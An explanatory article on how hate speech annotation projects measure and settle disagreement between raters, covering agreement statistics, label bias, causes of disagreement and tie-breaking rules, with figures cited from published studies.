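# How hate speech annotation projects handle disagreement between raters

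## How posts are labelled and how agreement is measured

Hate speech annotation means labelling posts from social media, forums and comment sections by whether they attack people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, an ethnicity or a gender. Researchers and companies use the resulting datasets to train and test programs that detect hate speech, and to estimate how much of it a platform carries. Raters (also called annotators, coders or labellers) assign the labels, though a language model can do the same job. People disagree about what counts as hateful, so most projects have several raters label each post, and their labels conflict on many posts.

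When raters disagree about a post, the project must decide whether to use the majority label, discard the post, ask more raters, refer it to an expert, or publish every rater's label. The choice affects how reproducible the labels are and can bias them.

### From sampled post to final label

Hate speech is rare in ordinary traffic. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, sampled tweets from a complete 24-hour record of Twitter and found that about 0.29 per cent were hateful, averaged over eight languages. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain about 29 hateful ones, so most projects look for posts where hate is more common. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages. They found that 73 were collected by searching for keywords or hashtags, 26 by gathering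 comments on particular pages or communities, and 25 by following particular users. Some projects combined these methods. The method largely determines how common hate is in the dataset, which affects the usual measures of agreement.

In the simplest labelling scheme, which 34 of the surveyed datasets use, raters decide only whether a post is hateful. Another 54 datasets arrange their labels in levels, and 43 of those begin with the same yes-or-no question. The broad decision is the parent label, and the more specific type beneath it (threat, insult, stereotype) is the subcategory label. Raters can agree on the parent label but disagree on the subcategory. Subcategory votes are also much scarcer, because only posts labelled hateful go on to receive a subcategory. Tonneau and colleagues started with 45,000 Indonesian tweets but had only 84 hateful ones on which to measure agreement about whether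 the hate was violent.

The project then draws raters from a rater pool, which may be three trained colleagues or a large online crowd. Each rater labels posts without seeing the others' answers, and these answers are the raw votes. A contested post is one whose raters did not all give the same label. The single label the project publishes for a post is its final label, which many papers call the gold label.

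Tonneau and colleagues recruited 36 raters, three for each language or country, and wrote guidelines based on Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. Three raters labelled each of 540,000 tweets as hate, offensive (abuse that does not target a protected group) or neutral. The team hid four tweets with known answers in every batch of 2,500, and a rater who mislabelled one had to redo the whole batch. Each tweet got the label that at least two raters chose, and the raters discussed it if all three chose differently. The study's first author then checked every tweet that at least one rater had labelled as hate and corrected the label if it did not follow the policy. Finally, two raters sorted the hateful tweets into violent and non-violent.

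One project used a vote, then a discussion, then an expert check. The vote settled nearly all the labels, but the most important ones, the hateful labels, were all reviewed by one person.

### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Raters also need to know whether to apply a set definition of hate speech, whatever they feel personally, or to give their own view. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first kind of instruction prescriptive and the second descriptive. A platform that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive ones. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also ties the choice to the dataset's intended use, and recommends the prescriptive kind for content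 moderation.

Many datasets fall between the two. Röttger and colleagues looked at eleven English-language datasets and could not assign two of the best known to either type. One gave raters a short definition that depended partly on the poster's perceived intent. The other listed eleven criteria, but one of them asked whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which leaves the decision to the rater's own judgment. In datasets like these, raters could disagree because they hold different opinions or because one of them misread the rules.

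To show how much the instructions matter, the same team randomly divided 60 crowd workers in the United Kingdom into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally found each tweet hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a one-sentence definition. The researchers measured agreement with κ (kappa), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

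| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group saw the same question as the prescriptive group, but its raters agreed no better than people who were giving their own opinion. The prescriptive group's higher agreement therefore came from its detailed guidelines, not from the wording of the question. The gap is probably wider than it would be in an ordinary dataset, because the researchers chose only tweets on which three earlier raters had split two to one, to provoke disagreement.

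The type of guideline also changes what a low κ means. Under prescriptive guidelines, it is a problem to fix, because raters misapplied the rules or the rules were unclear. Under descriptive guidelines, it may only reflect real differences of opinion. Röttger and colleagues argue that κ then measures at best how subjective the task is, not the quality of the dataset.

### Agreement beyond chance

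Suppose two raters label the same 1,000 posts. They both label 120 posts "hate" and 780 "not hate". They disagree on the other 100, of which rater A labels 50 "hate" and rater B labels the other 50 "hate".

| | B: hate | B: not hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: hate** | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| **A: not hate** | 50 | 780 | 830 |
| **Total** | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The raters gave the same answer on 900 posts, so their observed agreement, Aₒ, is 0.90. But most of these posts are not hateful, and two people who answered blindly, each choosing "not hate" 83 per cent of the time, would also match on most of them. Cohen's κ, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

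κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. For each label, multiply the share of posts to which rater A gave it by the share to which rater B gave it, then add up the products:

Aₑ = (0.17 × 0.17) + (0.83 × 0.83) ≈ 0.718

κ = (0.90 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) ≈ 0.65

The raters achieved about 65 per cent of the agreement that was available beyond chance. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives a more concrete reading of κ for cases where both raters use the rare label equally often. κ is then the share of one rater's "hate" posts that the other also called hate, less a small correction, so the 780 easy posts have little effect on it. Here that gives 120/170 − 50/830, or 0.65 again.

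Krippendorff's α (alpha) starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of votes on the same post that differ, which is 0.10 in the example. Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if someone threw all the votes into one pile and paired them at random. With n votes in the pile, of which nₖ carry label k:

Dₑ = Σₖ nₖ(n − nₖ) / (n(n − 1))

The example has 2,000 votes, 340 for "hate" and 1,660 for "not hate", so Dₑ ≈ 0.282 and α ≈ 0.646. α works with any number of raters and with missing votes. With α, a project can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that a split between "threat" and "insult" counts less than one between "threat" and "not hate". Fleiss' κ, which the experiment above used, extends the chance correction to three or more votes per post. It counts the pairs of votes that agree, so a two-to-one split scores one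 third.

Cohen's κ and α are nearly equal in the example because both raters chose "hate" equally often. The two measures can differ even when two raters label every post, although James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, calls them mathematically equivalent in that case. If rater A alone had chosen "hate" on all 100 contested posts, α would stay at 0.646 because the total votes for each label would be the same, but κ would rise to 0.652. Cohen's formula estimates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies, so it penalizes disagreement less when one rater chooses "hate" more often than the other. The difference is usually tiny in practice, but Artstein and Poesio prefer α or its close relatives for judging whether other raters could reproduce a set of labels.

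Correcting for chance can greatly change how strong agreement looks. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) reports two raters' agreement on six features of hostile posts, with 100 items for each. Raw agreement was 0.93 for both "action orientation" and "negative evaluation", but κ was 0.50 for the first and 0.73 for the second. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.86 and 0.74. Action orientation was evidently rarer, so agreeing that it was absent counted for less. Tonneau and colleagues found a larger gap when their raters also marked scams and adult content. Raw agreement passed 97 per cent for both, but κ averaged 0.71 across languages for adult content and only 0.25 for scams. Most tweets were not scams, and the raters agreed on those far more than on which tweets were scams.

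Raters who nearly always match can still get a low agreement score when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio defend this because careless raters who gave every post the dominant label would also nearly always match, and agreement on the rare label distinguishes careful raters from careless ones. In hate speech projects, the rare label is usually the one the project is trying to find.

There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable κ. A scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 calls values from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". Under a stricter convention from content analysis, values above 0.8 are good and those between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. The running example's κ is in the "substantial" range but just below 0.67. James recommends reporting a confidence interval as well. Cohen's large-sample approximation puts the example's 95 per cent interval at roughly 0.58 to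 0.71. With 100 posts instead of 1,000, the interval would be about three times as wide, so the κ values for the six hostile features are rough estimates.

All of these figures require that the raters worked alone. Artstein and Poesio, following Krippendorff, hold that once raters discuss their answers or settle them by vote, the results can no longer show whether a new team would reach the same labels. Reliability figures therefore have to be computed from the raw votes, and a κ computed after a project has settled its contested posts does not measure reliability in this sense.

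### Reliable labels can still be biased

Reliability is the extent to which repeating the labelling would give the same labels. Label bias is a systematic shift of the final labels in one direction, or against the judgement of one group. Agreement coefficients measure reliability, not label bias. Artstein and Poesio compare raters to witnesses, who may "share the same prejudice" and agree on something false.

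A mistake shared by both raters can make their labels look more reliable. In the running example, suppose that 30 of the 120 posts both raters called hateful are friendly messages in a dialect that neither knows well. If those 30 labels are corrected, the raters agree on 90 hateful posts and 810 others, and still disagree on the same 100. Observed agreement stays at 0.90, but κ falls from 0.65 to 0.58 because the hate label is now rarer and chance agreement is higher.

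Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found signs of this kind of error in real data. In a widely used corpus of about 25,000 tweets, the label "offensive" correlated with African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans (0.42). In a second corpus of about 100,000 tweets, the label "abusive" did too (0.35). These correlations alone don't establish error, since the tweets in one dialect might really have been ruder, and the first corpus was collected by searching for terms from a list of hate speech vocabulary.

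The team's experiment is stronger evidence because it held the tweets constant. The team took 1,351 tweets from the two corpora and collected five ratings of each from separate groups of raters. One group saw only the text. Another was also told which dialect the tweet was probably in and reminded that dialect hints at the author's race. Raters said whether the tweet could offend anyone, and the team scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For tweets in African American English, the average fell from 0.55 without the dialect information to 0.44 with it. Pairs of raters agreed 76 per cent of the time on this question, with a κ of 0.48, which is moderate and ordinary for the field. A project could not have told from these agreement figures that one extra line of context could change its labels. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as white, so the experiment does not show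 how a different pool would have answered.

Other corpora have the same problem. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and compared their predictions for African American and Standard American English. They found evidence of systematic racial bias in all five.

### How projects settle contested posts

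The survey by Wang and colleagues is the best available count of what projects do with conflicting votes.

| What the project did | Datasets (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Took the majority vote | 48 |
| Brought in additional raters | 27 |
| Discarded contested posts | 9 |
| Held a meeting to resolve them | 8 |
| Used another method | 12 |
| Did not report a method | 31 |
| Not applicable | 16 |

The rows add up to 151 because a dataset can count in more than one. For instance, the corpus of 25,000 tweets that Sap and colleagues examined appears under both majority vote and discarding, because its makers took the majority label where there was one and dropped tweets that had none. For 31 datasets, almost a quarter, users cannot learn from the documentation how the final labels were chosen.

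The boundaries between the rows are also unclear. Wang and colleagues list one abuse dataset under additional raters, although Röttger and colleagues say it was labelled through group adjudication led by experts. Wang and colleagues list another as "not applicable", although Röttger and colleagues say an expert resolved its disagreements. The 27 datasets in the second row therefore mix two procedures that can have quite different effects: asking more ordinary raters to vote, and giving the decision to an adjudicator, whose ruling replaces the votes.

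The "other" row includes tie rules, which are fixed rules for choosing the final label when no label has the most votes. One project labelled a post hateful whenever its raters tied. Others set their own threshold for how many "hate" votes a post needed. Two raters who disagree are always tied, so the running example needs a step like this. The same votes yield 220 hateful posts if the 100 contested posts count as hate and 120 if they do not.

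Two other procedures do not have their own rows in the table. A project can keep a post's parent label and drop only the subcategory label its raters disagreed on. Alternatively, it can leave the disagreement unresolved and publish every raw vote or the share of raters who chose each label, which researchers call a soft label.

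## Why raters disagree, and how a project can tell

The right way to settle a disputed label depends on why the raters disagreed. If one of them clicked the wrong button, a second look will fix the label. If they all understood the post and the rules and still differ, there is no mistake to fix, and a vote only shows which opinion was more common among the people the project hired.

Most disagreements have one or more of five causes:

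| Cause | What happened | What the project can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater misread the post, misclicked or stopped paying attention | Recheck the label |
| Missing context | The raters lacked information, such as the post being answered | Supply the context and relabel |
| Unclear guidelines | The rules do not cover the case or allow two readings | Rewrite the rule and relabel |
| Different thresholds | The raters understood the post alike but drew the line at different points | Keep all the votes |
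| Identity or experience | The raters' backgrounds led them to understand the post differently | Change the rater pool |

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on toxic comments, separates disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, time or expertise from disagreement that does not. Slips, missing context and unclear guidelines mostly cause the first kind, and different thresholds for what counts as hate speech mostly cause the second. A rater's identity can cause either kind, since a rater may not know a dialect, or may know it well and still interpret a remark differently from another rater.

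### Slips, missing context and unclear rules

Slips are hard to spot in ordinary posts because nobody knows the right answer in advance, so projects plant posts on which nearly everyone agrees. Many take them from HateCheck, a set of clear-cut posts written to test hate speech detectors. According to *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), four out of five raters agreed with the intended label on 99.4 per cent of the original English posts. A rater who misses one is probably not reading carefully. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues planted three such posts in a survey of 1,228 American adults and dropped 371 people who failed them or did not confirm that they understood the definition of hate speech.

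Projects can recheck labels as part of another annotation task. In the last annotation step of *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), raters marked the words that made each post toxic and checked the earlier toxicity label at the same time. If the label looked wrong, three raters labelled the post again and the majority decided.

Raters usually see a post without the conversation around it, so someone who quotes an insult to condemn it can look like the person who wrote it. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which raters changed their judgement of most comments after seeing more context.

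When guidelines are unclear, raters make up their own rules. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* recommends settling five points in advance: which groups count as targets, whether a group's social status matters, who is speaking, what kind of negative reference counts, and what consequence the post might have. A pilot can then expose the remaining gaps. In *HateDay* (2024), an earlier report on the one-day Twitter sample, the three raters for each language labelled 100 posts at a time until their α reached 0.7 before starting on the real data.

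Detailed rules take time to learn and apply. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), two raters without criteria finished in 4 and 4.5 hours. Two others trained for 5 hours on explicit criteria, then labelled for 7 and 8 hours. The trained raters rated their confidence at 4.5 and 4 out of 5, and the untrained raters at 2 and 3. These results are only suggestive with two people in each group, especially since one of the trained raters had already studied African American English, the dialect of many of the posts.

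### Thresholds and backgrounds

Raters with different thresholds can agree about everything in a post except whether it is bad enough to count as hate speech. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that raters split only between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 42.6 per cent of the contested test posts in the HateXplain dataset. A project with descriptive guidelines should keep such votes, while one with prescriptive guidelines can treat the disagreement as a sign of unclear guidelines, define the threshold in its rules and relabel the posts.

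Disagreements that come from identity or experience divide raters by group. One of the two untrained raters above had trouble accurately understanding many posts in African American English. More votes from people unfamiliar with the dialect would not help, so the project needs raters who know it.

### Asking the same rater again

A project can have the same people label some posts twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answers. A rater's identity stays the same between rounds, so a changed answer usually comes from a slip or from wavering over an ambiguous or borderline post. Few researchers run this test. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves, only one of which was about abusive language.

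Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tested how consistently raters judge hate speech. They asked German speakers who were fluent in English to judge 96 texts, half in each language, and to judge them again after at least two weeks. Of the 28 people who finished both rounds, the team analysed the 22 who answered every planted check correctly. These raters repeated their own answer 74.5 per cent of the time (κ = 0.49) and agreed with one another 64.2 per cent of the time (κ = 0.28). The most consistent rater repeated 91.6 per cent of their answers. The least consistent repeated only 20 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin, despite passing every check.

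Raters saw half the texts in the other language the second time, but this did not make them less consistent. They repeated 76.9 per cent of their answers on those texts and 72.3 per cent on the unchanged ones. Consistency also did not keep falling among raters who returned later, up to eight weeks after the first round, so two weeks may be a long enough gap.

In the second study, *Consistency is Key*, 16 American crowd workers did four labelling tasks and repeated them two weeks later. Each task had 50 items on which earlier raters had disagreed. On offensive language, the workers agreed with their own earlier labels 74.4 per cent of the time and with each other 68.3 per cent of the time. Both studies used crowd workers with little supervision. In an earlier study of abusive language, closely supervised experts agreed with their own earlier labels at a κ of 0.89.

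Self-contradiction limits how far two raters can agree with each other. Suppose that whenever rater A sees a certain post, A calls it hateful with probability p, and that rater B does so with probability q. A gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the same formula with q applies to B. The two agree with each other with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which can be rewritten as:

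agreement between A and B = average of their self-agreement − (p − q)²

The expected agreement between raters A and B equals their average agreement with themselves minus the square of the difference between their probabilities of calling a post hateful, so it cannot exceed that average. If both call a post hateful 80 per cent of the time, each repeats the same answer only 68 per cent of the time, and they agree with each other at the same rate, although they hold exactly the same view. If B's probability is 30 per cent instead, their agreement falls to 38 per cent.

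In the bilingual study, this means raters could have agreed on at most 74.5 per cent of comparisons. They disagreed on about 36 per cent, and about 26 points of that would have remained even if they had all held identical views. The other 10 points or so reflect lasting differences between people. For the offensive posts in the second study, the corresponding figures are about 26 and 6 points. Recruiting raters with more similar backgrounds would therefore have removed only the smaller part of the disagreement.

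The samples are small, and the formula assumes that the second answer does not depend on the first. The ceiling looks higher than it is when raters remember and repeat their first answers, and lower when they change their minds between rounds. Voting cancels out some of the inconsistency. The majority label of the 22 raters stayed the same on 88.4 per cent of the texts.

Label timestamps can also reveal drifting attention. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Setswana sentiment project with three raters. κ was 0.98 on tweets that the raters labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on those labelled more than a day apart. The 0.98 is high enough that the raters may have been conferring. Two of them also showed signs of labelling mechanically.

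### Showing raters a definition

If raters disagree because they have different ideas of what "hate speech" means, giving them a definition should help them agree. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* with 56 people and 20 German tweets about refugees. They randomly assigned participants to one of two online surveys. In one, 25 people saw Twitter's policy on hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. The other 31 people saw no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was on a six-point scale.

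Reliability was very low in both groups, with α between 0.18 and 0.29 across the three questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. But people who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6 per cent of the tweets, against 17.6 per cent in the other group. They gave different answers to the hate speech and ban questions in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that participants partly adjusted their own opinions to fit the definition. Since the policy is a list of things Twitter forbids, some may have treated the two questions as one. Either way, a definition can shift labels in one direction without making them more reliable.

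Missing context was probably not the main problem, because the team had already removed replies, retweets, tweets with links or pictures, and tweets that were hard to understand. Unfamiliarity with the definitions probably wasn't either, because the researchers' α was only 0.38 when they had labelled the corpus themselves, with two people labelling each tweet.

That leaves unclear guidelines and different thresholds as likely causes. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues makes unclear guidelines more plausible, since detailed guidelines produced high agreement and a one-sentence definition did not. If a short definition does not improve agreement, a project should therefore try detailed rules on a sample of posts before concluding that its raters' views are irreconcilable.

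### Sorting contested posts by cause

Another option is to read the contested posts and judge why each one divided the raters. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, did this for 2,574 English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Five crowd workers had labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and at least one had dissented. A trained linguist assigned each tweet a main cause:

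| Main cause | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity (swearing, threats, divisive topics) | 1,699 | 66% |
| Ambiguity (sarcasm, metaphor, reported speech) | 503 | 20% |
| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
| Sloppy labelling | 12 | 0.5% |

The linguist found only 10 clear cases of carelessness among the 1,056 tweets on which four raters agreed and one did not. The makers of the dataset had already screened out poor raters, though, so careless errors will be more common in projects without that screening.

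The figure for subjectivity is less reliable. The linguist worked only from the tweets and votes, and inferred "personal bias" largely from whether the topic was divisive. The scheme also has no category for unclear guidelines, so a tweet that divided raters because the rules did not mention swearing would probably count as subjective. About 40 per cent of the tweets had more than one cause of disagreement, and the table counts only the first. A second linguist sorted 200 of the tweets and agreed moderately with the first linguist (κ = 0.59).

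The share of disagreement attributed to each cause also varies between datasets. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) sorted 400 posts whose labels differed between countries, and attributed 44.3 per cent of the disagreement to ambiguity and 37.5 per cent to subjectivity.

In principle, having raters label the same posts again could show why they disagree, so that readers need not guess. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that a post is subjective if raters disagree with each other but each gives the same label again, and ambiguous or badly labelled if they also contradict themselves. To check this, two researchers read the items from their second study and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their judgements did not predict how consistent the raters had been. The two researchers also agreed only weakly with each other on the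 offensive posts (κ = 0.26). The method remains unproven for individual posts, and careful reading is not a reliable way to test it.

### Questionnaires for raters

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, studied what raters respond to in a post and whether that depends on who they are. They collected 98 definitions of hate speech, interviewed seven researchers and worked with ten experts to write 39 statements, such as "This post encourages violence." They then had 170 people rate one hateful and one neutral post on these statements and take a short personality test. Statistical analysis reduced the list to 13 statements covering five aspects of a post, including violence and groundless accusation.

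The answers varied with age and personality, and Sang and Stanton conclude that both had a "substantial influence" on how people judged the posts. For age, their data do not fully support this. People over and under 33 interpreted the statements in much the same way and differed mainly in how widely their answers varied, which does not show that either group sees more hate. Only 27 of the 170 people were in the older group, and because the study included only one hateful post, it cannot separate differences between raters from peculiarities of that post. Sang and Stanton call for tests on a wider range of posts.

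The survey by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gives better evidence that raters' attitudes matter. The 857 people who passed its checks rated eight social groups on traits such as friendliness and intelligence, then labelled 56 posts, seven about each group. People put about 3 per cent more hate labels on posts about a group for every extra point of intelligence they credited to it on an eight-point scale. Their odds of disagreeing with other raters rose by about 25 per cent for every point lower they rated the group's intelligence. The team chose posts that expert raters had found contentious, so the effects may be smaller on ordinary posts.

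They also used a Rasch model, a technique from educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. When hate labels replace correct answers, the model estimates a rater's tendency to label posts as hate instead of a pupil's ability. A project whose raters all label the same posts can use this model to estimate their thresholds without a questionnaire.

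### Where disagreement falls

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also measured disagreement in the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three of 18 trained research assistants. They calculated the observed disagreement from Krippendorff's α separately for each post, so with three raters a unanimous post scores 0 and a two-to-one split scores 0.67. The average was 0.50 for posts that the majority labelled as hate and 0.13 for the rest. If every post had exactly three raters, about three quarters of the posts labelled as hate would have had a dissenter, compared with about a fifth of the others.

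Random mistakes can produce the same gap when hate is rare, so the gap does not prove that hateful posts are more subjective. In a hypothetical set of posts, 5 per cent are truly hateful, and each of three raters independently catches 60 per cent of those and wrongly flags 7 per cent of the others. The average disagreement is then about 0.50 on the posts with a majority for hate and 0.13 on the rest, even though the raters do not differ in opinion. The finding does show that a project that discards or overrules contested posts will do so to a larger share of its hate labels than of its other labels.

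Raters also disagreed more on posts that mentioned a social group (0.30) than on posts that did not (0.13). But among the hateful posts, they agreed more when the post named a group, perhaps because they did not have to work out who the target was. A project looking for missing context or gaps in its rules could start with the hateful posts that name no group.

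## Majority votes and rules for breaking ties

Taking the majority label is the most common way to settle a contested post, and it requires no votes beyond those already collected. When two or more labels tie for the most votes, the project needs a rule for breaking the tie, and the choice of rule can change how many posts are labelled as hate.

### How ties arise

Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, define the majority vote in a way that covers ties. Raters of their Turkish tweets could tick several labels for one tweet, so the team counted the ticks for each label:

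c_l(x) = number of raters who ticked label l for post x

The result of the vote is the set of labels with the highest count:

M(x) = { l : c_l(x) is the highest count for post x }

A post has a clear majority if one label gets more votes than any other. If several labels share the highest count, the post is tied. In one example, rater A ticks label 0, B ticks 3 and 4, and C ticks 4 and 5, so label 4 wins with two votes. A "majority" in this sense can be as few as two votes from five raters.

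Two raters tie whenever they disagree. Three raters cannot tie when choosing between "hate" and "not hate", but with three labels they tie if each picks a different one. If a post is so unclear that each label is equally likely, this happens 22 per cent of the time. Ties become more common as projects add labels or let raters choose more than one. The test counts in an earlier version of the Turkish paper imply that about 14 per cent of tweets were tied when the team used four labels, and about 8 per cent when it used only "hate" and "no hate".

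The team counted ticks instead of raters, so three raters could tie on a yes-or-no question. A rater who ticked two kinds of hate added two votes for "hate", enough to tie with two colleagues who ticked "no hate". A rater who ticked three kinds outvoted both colleagues. A project that merges its labels into broader ones can avoid this by giving each rater one vote on the broader label.

Some projects use a majority vote only when raters still disagree after discussion. For *SarcasTraps* (2026), a set of Turkish posts about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, and migrants, three raters labelled each post alone and then met to discuss their disagreements. They reached consensus on all but five posts and settled those by majority vote.

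### One post under each rule

The Turkish team numbered its labels from 0 to 5 and treated them as ordered by severity. Label 0 is no hate, label 1 is exclusion or discrimination, labels 2 and 3 cover symbolization and exaggeration, and labels 4 and 5 cover swearing and threats.

Suppose a rude, slightly menacing tweet demands that refugees get no state help. Rater A thinks it is a harsh political opinion and ticks 0. Rater B ticks 1, and Rater C ticks 4 and 5. Each of these four labels has one tick, so the tied set is {0, 1, 4, 5}.

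| Rule | Final label | Hate? |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the tied labels | 0, 1, 4 or 5 | Three times in four |
| Lowest tied label | 0 | No |
| Highest tied label | 5 | Yes |
| Mean of the tied labels | 2.5, rounded to 2 or 3 | Yes |
| Divided votes, then random pick | 0 or 1 | Half the time |
| Divided votes, then lowest | 0 | No |
| Divided votes, then highest | 1 | Yes |
| Divided votes, then mean | 0.5, rounded to 0 or 1 | Depends on the rounding |
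| Most severe label that any rater ticked | 5 | Yes |

The lowest-label rule gives "no hate" although two of the three raters found the tweet hateful. Those two chose different kinds of hate, so each kind only tied with rater A's vote for "no hate". A project can prevent this by first settling the parent label ("hate" or "no hate"), with one vote per rater. Here "hate" wins two to one, and the tie rule only has to choose among labels 1, 4 and 5.

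The mean can produce a label that nobody ticked. It also treats the labels as evenly spaced, which they are not in the team's own data. Raters scored the strength of the hate in each tweet from 0 to 10, and the average scores for the six labels were 0.15, 4.59, 4.94, 5.01, 5.81 and 6.26. The step from label 0 to label 1 is larger than all the others together. With only two labels, the mean of a tie is always 0.5, which some programming languages, including Python, round down to 0. The mean rule then gives the same label as the lowest-label rule, which would explain their identical scores in the two-label experiments.

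In the rows with divided votes, each rater has one vote, split equally among the labels they ticked. C's labels get half a vote each and drop out, leaving a tie between 0 and 1. Dehghan and colleagues use the weights to account for differences in raters' confidence. Dividing the vote does resolve some ties, but a rater may tick two kinds of hate because the tweet contains both, and may be quite sure that it is hateful. Here the weighting discards the two most severe labels because C found more wrong with the tweet than B did.

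### Which way each rule moves the share of hate

In the running example, where two raters split on 100 of 1,000 posts, the lowest-label rule gives 120 hateful posts and the highest-label rule gives 220. Random picks give about 170, which matches how often each rater chose "hate". Two runs of the random pick would differ on about 50 of the 100 contested posts, so a project that uses it should at least publish which labels were picked at random.

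The choice of rule also affects results on real data. In the earlier Turkish test set, about 44 per cent of the tweets counted as hate under the lowest-label rule. If every tied tweet had been labelled "hate" instead, the share would have been about 52 per cent.

A rule under which the most severe label wins is stronger than the highest-label rule when a post has more than two raters, because it also overrides clear majorities. One vote for "hate" then outweighs any number against. Imagine a borderline post that 30 per cent of the rater pool would call hateful, and three raters drawn at random:

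| Votes needed for "hate" | Chance that the post is labelled hate |
|---|---|
| At least one of three | 66% |
| At least two of three | 22% |
| All three | 3% |

*Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (2020) labels a tweet toxic if at least one rater marked any kind of offence, the loosest of these thresholds. According to the paper, requiring all raters to agree would bias a model towards flagging only evident offences. The dataset includes the labels at different levels of agreement, so users can choose another threshold.

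Averaging can have nearly the same effect as a one-vote rule. In a separate experiment, the Turkish team turned the strength scores into yes-or-no labels by counting a tweet as hate if its mean score was above 0.5. With three raters, a single score of 2 out of 10 is enough to label a tweet as hate, even if the other two raters gave it 0.

*MexHat* (Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante, 2026) used severity to settle disagreements over video clips in Mexican Spanish. Two raters labelled each clip as hate speech, offensive or neither, and they disagreed on about 466 of 1,378 clips (34 per cent). In those cases the team always kept the more severe label, to guarantee examples of each class. The final labels were 202 hate speech, 536 offensive and 640 neither.

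The paper does not report how many of the 202 hate clips had only one vote for hate, but the label counts and the reported κ of 0.42 suggest that it was roughly half. The rule also produced too few hate clips for a classifier to learn from. The team's best model reached an F1 score of 0.17 on hate speech. F1 combines the share of hateful clips a model finds with the share of its hate predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The training set had only 116 hate clips, so scarcity may explain the low score just as well as doubtful labels do.

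Ayele, Jalew and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech*, used the majority vote and broke ties by severity. Five raters labelled each of about 8,300 Amharic tweets as hate, offensive, normal or indeterminate. When two labels had two votes each, "hate" had priority, followed by "offensive", "indeterminate" and "normal". A tweet could therefore be labelled hate even though three of its five raters had chosen something else.

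The intensity ratings from the same project show how weak the support for a hate label could be. Raters also scored hatefulness from 1 to 5, with 0 for normal tweets. Tweets that all five raters called hate averaged 3.56, while all tweets with hate as their final label averaged 2.48. The lowest average among the latter was 0.4, or two points in total from five raters, which fits a tweet that two raters gave the lowest hate score and three did not consider hateful. The paper does not report how many labels depended on the tie rule, and some hate labels with two votes will have won outright because the other three votes went to three different labels.

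A project can also apply a severity ranking before anyone counts votes. *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (Kulkarni, Masud and colleagues, 2023) ranks its four labels in the order hate, offensive, provocative, neutral. To reduce disagreement, the team included this order in the flowchart that each rater follows, so a rater who thinks a tweet fits two definitions gives it the more severe label. This can raise the share of tweets labeled hate, as a tie rule that favors the more severe label does, but the effect is not visible in the raw votes because every rater has already applied the ranking.

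A severity rule makes sense when missing a hateful post is worse than flagging a harmless one, for instance when people will review every flagged post. It works much less well for estimating how much hate a platform carries, because the estimate then depends partly on the rule.

### Weighting votes by reliability

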